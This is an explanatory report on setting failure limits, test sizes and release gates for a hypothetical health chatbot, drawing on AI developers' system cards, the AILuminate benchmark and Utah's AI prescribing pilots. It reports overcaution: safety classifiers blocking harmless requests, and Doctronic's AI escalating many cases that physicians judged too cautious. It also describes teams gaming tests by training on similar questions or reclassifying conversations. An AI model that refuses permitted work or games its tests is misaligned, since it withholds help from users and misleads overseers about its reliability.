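Blocked low-risk requests make up most of what Anthropic calls a *safety margin*. Classifiers make mistakes, so if they blocked only what looked clearly dangerous, some dangerous requests would get through. With a margin, they allow only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that it would block more harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, calls that model's wider margin temporary while the company works to reduce false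 alarms.

The invented assistant could use a margin where medication questions border on suicide and self-harm. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be a careful parent or may be planning an overdose. If the assistant offers crisis support only when a user mentions wanting to die, it will miss people who don't say so, but offering it whenever a question comes near a lethal dose will sometimes puzzle the parent. If 2% of medication conversations fell into this margin and nearly all were innocent, about 2,400 users a month would see a crisis message they didn't need. That would do little harm if the assistant still answered the question, but a lot if it refused.

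Anthropic's categories determine what the model may do, while the tiers in the example determine how much testing a subdomain needs. Testers can use the two together by counting missed requests in the first two categories and needless blocks in the last. In its description of the categories, Anthropic doesn't state what share of prohibited requests the classifiers may miss.

### OpenAI's hard test sets

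OpenAI's cards also report scores for separate categories of prohibited content. AI graders check each response against the policy for its category, and OpenAI's main measure is the share of responses that don't break it. In October 2025, the company added tests for mental health and *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A chatbot can do harm in both subjects without giving dangerous instructions.

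In its announcement of the same update, OpenAI compared the old and new versions of its default model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject. Acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% on mental health, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. With 1,000 independent conversations, the margin of error on a score of 91% is less than two points, so a developer can measure performance on suicide and self-harm much more precisely than ± 14%.

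The company warns that its hard test sets don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails people in a crisis. The rates Williams and colleagues measured in real use can't be used for this either, because most of the replies they counted had nothing to do with self-harm.

OpenAI also reports that, after the update, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its desired behavior. The share that still falls short can't be determined from that reduction alone, because it depends on the share before the update. If 5% of responses fell short before, 1% to 1.75% still do. If 0.5% did, 0.1% to 0.175% still do, which is close to the limit for the top tier in the example.

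These tests have become a regular part of OpenAI's reporting. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company said GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Higher scores on a fixed test are limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit for a later model six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Those tests concern whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the caution applies equally to a perfect score on a suicide test.

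### A shared benchmark with a published limit

Each developer writes its own tests, so a buyer can't compare two system cards to decide which model handles self-harm better. Shared benchmarks are meant to solve this problem. One is AILuminate, whose version 1.0 was released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Its 24,000 prompts, half of them secret, cover 12 hazards, including suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. A system receives a grade for each hazard and an overall grade.

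The five grades run from poor to excellent. Most of them depend on how a system compares with a reference built from existing models, so a "good" system does about as well as the reference. The top grade instead has a fixed requirement that fewer than 0.1% of responses break the standard.

That is also the example's limit for urgent symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, but the evidence behind it is weaker. If the 12,000 secret prompts are divided evenly, each hazard has about 1,000. For a system that passes all 1,000, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit. The same limit also applies to every hazard, however serious a failure would be. The categories are too broad for a health assistant, because health advice is grouped with legal and financial advice. The prompts are single questions, so this version can't find the failures that appeared in Anthropic's long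 conversations.

### Why the system cards have no such limits

In the sections of the Fable 5.1 card on harmful requests, child safety and mental health, Anthropic reports scores by subject but no minimum score, and mostly compares the model with earlier ones. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card does the same. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly about illegal substances, and comparable on child safety and mental health. OpenAI's October figures are also comparisons with an earlier version. As with devices that only have to match a predicate, several small declines in a row could each look acceptable even if the total decline would not.

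Developers may have limits that they don't publish. Anthropic doesn't explain why these sections include none, but it has given several reasons for caution about the scores. It grades strictly, uses different rules for each area, and tests without some of the safeguards that protect real users. On suicide, Anthropic points out that a user's intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear.

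These are good reasons not to treat a failed test as equivalent to an injured user, but weaker reasons against having a limit, because a developer can set one on its own test's scale. It could require, for example, that the app handle at least 95% of hard conversations about suicide appropriately, and test enough conversations to show it. When the test changes, the developer can run the previous model on the new test and adjust the limit openly. Anthropic already reruns earlier models after such updates, so the extra work would be small.

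A stronger objection is that a published limit gives a developer a reason to keep its test easy. AILuminate partly avoids this problem because someone other than the developer writes the questions. But without any limit, a reader of the Fable 5.1 card can't tell whether 94% ± 7% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one, or whether the developer would have released the model even at 85%.

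## Deciding on release and revising the tiers afterwards

After testing, the company behind the invented assistant has to turn five sets of results into a release decision. It could combine them into one harm-weighted average or require each subdomain to meet its own standard. These two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same results.

### Averages and gates

A harm-weighted average amounts to the assistant's expected serious harms a month, and the limits together allow about 1.3. If the company approved any version below that total, good results in one subdomain could offset bad ones in another. For example, cutting the failure rate in general wellness from 5% to zero would prevent 0.125 serious harms a month. The failure rate for suicide and self-harm could then rise from 0.1% to 0.225% without changing the total, which would raise the risk to each person in crisis from 1 in 50,000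 to about 1 in 22,000.

Cruder weights make this much worse. In the example, a crisis failure is 2,000 times as likely to cause harm as a wellness failure. If the company gave it only 24 times the weight, the ratio of severe to mild harm in NOHARM's scoring, the same improvement in wellness would offset a crisis failure rate of about 10.5%. Crisis conversations would then cause 10.5 serious harms a month, about 100 times the limit.

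Gates prevent these trades, including some that would save lives. For example, a new version might cut medication failures from 0.5% to 0.2% but raise crisis failures from 0.1% to 0.15%. The gate for suicide and self-harm would block it, even though it would cause about 0.3 fewer serious harms a month in total. The company can sometimes get the lower failure rate in both areas by using the new version for medication questions and the old one for crisis conversations.

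### Blocking a safe assistant by chance

Each additional gate also makes a safe assistant more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent gates, it will fail at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

The invented assistant has only five gates, but if no failures are allowed, even a version with a tenth of the permitted failure rates would pass each gate about 74% of the time and all five only 23% of the time. Allowing one failure per gate, with the extra tests this requires, raises the chance of passing all five to about 66%. Allowing two raises it to about 88% but requires roughly twice the original number of tests.

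A team whose assistant narrowly fails the gate will want to run it again. With three attempts, an unchanged version exactly at the limit would pass at least once about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% the gate is meant to allow. The company can plan for one retry by allowing 2.5% for each of two attempts. Each attempt in a top-tier subdomain then requires 3,688 clean tests instead of 2,995.

Having many gates isn't a reason to loosen them. A subdomain that exceeds its limit still has to pass its own gate, and its chance of passing stays below 5% however many other gates there are.

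A sensible compromise is to keep gates for the tiers where failures are most likely to kill and use an average for the rest. In the example, medication questions, urgent symptoms, and suicide and self-harm would each have a gate, while wellness and billing would share a combined limit of 5%. Wellness could then fail 8% of the time if billing failed no more than 3.75% of the time, which would add about one serious harm every 13 months compared with a 5% rate. Capping each at 10% would keep either from becoming useless. If each of the three gates allowed two failures, the assistant whose failure rates are a tenth of those permitted would pass all three about 92% of the time.

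### When one subdomain fails

If the assistant passes everywhere except in suicide and self-harm, the company doesn't have to choose between releasing all of it and releasing nothing.

The developer could restrict the assistant from handling the subject. Restrictions work best when a simple rule can recognize the excluded cases. Software that picks drugs from a list can never prescribe one that isn't on it, but a chatbot has to recognize a forbidden subject in whatever words the user chooses. Restriction also works poorly in a crisis, because a person who mentions suicidal thoughts and reads "I can't discuss this" gets no help.

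Routing crisis conversations to a person or a better system avoids that problem only when the sorting component recognizes them. If it catches 95%, the assistant still handles 250 a month. If the assistant fails in 10% of those, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, even if the crisis workers never make a mistake. To meet the limit, the sorting component could miss no more than 1%. The company would also need about 16 full-time people to handle the 4,750 conversations the sorting component catches, at 30 minutes each.

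Release under review means that a person checks the assistant's answers, initially before users see them. This suits tasks such as prescription renewals, where a patient can usually wait an hour for approval. For a patient with chest pain, the delay could cause the harm that the review was meant to prevent.

The last option is to delay the release, which is right when nobody can reliably keep users away from the failed subdomain, since a user who came about a bill may mention an overdose. But a delay also withholds the parts that work, and some users will turn to something worse in the meantime.

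### Staged review in Utah

Utah is using staged review for AI prescribing. The state's AI office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began using AI there to issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from drugs that patients put on their skin, and it excludes minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

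1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists similar requirements but adds that the system must not miss a single *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that requires the system to block the case or hand it to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage,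 daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

Staged review continues the testing, because every case a physician checks is a test on a real patient. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.0%, and if the first 500 contain none, it is 0.6%. An error that affects 1 patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100 and an 8% chance of not appearing among the first 500. A bound of 0.6% may well be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes irritate the skin, but it would be six times the limit for urgent symptoms.

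The agreement benchmark is less demanding than 100 clean cases. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach the benchmark on 100 cases about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fall short about 21% of the time. How strict the hard-stop rule is depends on how many patients who should be stopped apply. If 5 of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the system stops all of them, it could still be missing up to 45% of pregnant applicants. Testers can measure this miss rate much faster with invented patients before the launch.

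In the third stage, the number of cases in the sample matters, not the percentage. A 10% sample gives physicians 100 cases a month if there are 1,000 prescriptions, but only five if there are 50. At five cases a month, a year without an error would only put the upper bound on the error rate at 4.9%.

### Counting by medication group

Utah's earlier pilots cover prescription renewals. The first, run by Doctronic, includes about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that, under the original terms, physicians would check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state later changed the rule, and each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

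This is the same choice as testing subdomains separately rather than the whole area. If 250 clean cases were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have 25 cases and an upper bound of 11.3%, compared with 1.2% for a group with 250 clean cases of its own. Under the old rule, a rarely used group could have moved to lighter review before a physician had checked any of its cases. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats).

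Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and its benchmarks are stricter than the one for acne. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians check in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. The higher requirement for the second group makes sense because fewer mistakes will be caught in time. Even so, nine disagreements in 1,000 would meet it, and the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

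Physicians' agreement with an AI system doesn't by itself show that the system is safe, because a disagreement may concern a missing laboratory result or a dangerous drug combination. Utah therefore has someone rate the risk of each disagreement in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

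Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two physicians approved it. But the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fair check would also give a second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

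In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, dissatisfied with these safeguards, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That is a good reason during the first stage, but it no longer applies once the second begins.

### Signs that a tier is wrong

Some subdomains will turn out to be more dangerous than the company thought. The clearest sign is that failures hurt people more often than the harm chance predicts. At its 5% limit, general wellness should cause about one serious harm every eight months. If the estimates were right, the chance of two in any given month would be less than 1%.

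A correct rating can also go out of date as people start using the assistant for riskier things. Suppose 5% of medication conversations are about insulin, where a failure has a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm, compared with an average of 1 in 1,000 across all medication questions. If insulin's share grows to 20%, the average rises to about 1 in 600. The acceptable failure rate then falls from 0.5% to about 0.3%, although the assistant answers each question as well as before.

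Sometimes the company itself causes this drift. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety but hopes to add some diabetes drugs later. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's contract (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) guards against this by limiting the company to the approved proposal and requiring all parties to sign any change.

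Adjusting the settings can have the same effect as adding drugs. Doctronic's AI escalated 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations too cautious, which is about 87 in every 1,000 requests. One of the company's founders said it could tune the system to approve more. If the new settings approved all 87 but also approved 10 requests that did need a physician, 10 of 817 approved renewals, or 1.2%, would be mistakes. The earlier reviews of approved renewals couldn't have revealed these mistakes, because the old settings sent those requests to a physician. The state called the caution welcome and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

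Many incidents never reach the company. A relative, for example, may not know that someone who died had asked a chatbot for help. The Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of the Doctronic pilot, which is reassuring mainly because physicians were approving everything. Without such review, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. At its limits, the invented assistant would cause about 16 serious harms a year. If families reported one in twenty, there would be a 45% chance of no reports in a year. The company therefore has to look for failures itself, by having experts read random conversations and by asking a sample of users what they did next.

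Developers can also make the assistant look better than it is. A team under pressure to pass the gate for urgent symptoms may train on questions similar to those in the test. If the assistant then fails 0.1% of the old tests and 2% of newly written ones, it has probably learned the test. Other teams may neglect wellness because nobody checks it closely. They may also reclassify awkward conversations, much as companies can game a legal list of high-risk uses. If the share of conversations classified as urgent symptoms drops from 2.5% to 2% while users write about the same things as before, 5,000 conversations a month have moved to a tier with weaker tests.

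### Triggers for moving a subdomain

The company should decide in advance what will make it change a tier, because after an incident someone will always have a reason to wait. Its rules might look like this.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant gains a new power, such as ordering prescriptions | Estimate the harm chance again before launch |
| Traffic in a subdomain grows by a quarter | Recalculate its limit from the monthly cap |
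| A failure in a low-tier subdomain leads to serious harm | Move that kind of conversation up at once, then investigate |
| Failures in urgent symptoms lead to three serious harms in a month | Send these conversations to nurses until the team finds the cause |
| The share of conversations sorted into the top tier falls by a fifth | Have experts read a sample of those sorted lower |
| The assistant fails new tests clearly more often than old ones | Replace the old tests and repeat the gate |

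The number of incidents needed to set off each trigger should depend on how many the company expects. In Utah's acne pilot, a single severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician approval for every case. This works because such events should be very rare with acne creams. The urgent-symptoms subdomain would have an average of 0.5 serious harms a month even at its limit, so the same rule would have a 39% chance of shutting it down each month. Requiring three serious harms in a month would lower that chance to about 1.4%. The company should still investigate every serious harm, because a single case can expose a fault that is easy to fix.

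Moving a subdomain down should take much more evidence than moving it up, because wrongly moving it down risks lives rather than money. As with device classes, the company needs evidence that failures rarely lead to harm, not just that failures are rare. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures cause serious harm takes about 3,000 failures with no serious harm among them. Medication questions would produce that many in five months at a failure rate of 0.5%, if someone found every failure and followed it up. Urgent symptoms, with 25 failures a month at its limit, would take ten years.

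Even that count would be too optimistic. If a company discovers that it told someone with a stroke to wait until Monday, it has to contact that person immediately, which may prevent the harm it is trying to count. Experience alone will therefore never justify a lower tier for urgent symptoms. Emergency doctors might still agree that one narrow kind of question, such as when to have stitches removed, never belonged with urgent symptoms, and the company could move only those questions to a lower tier.
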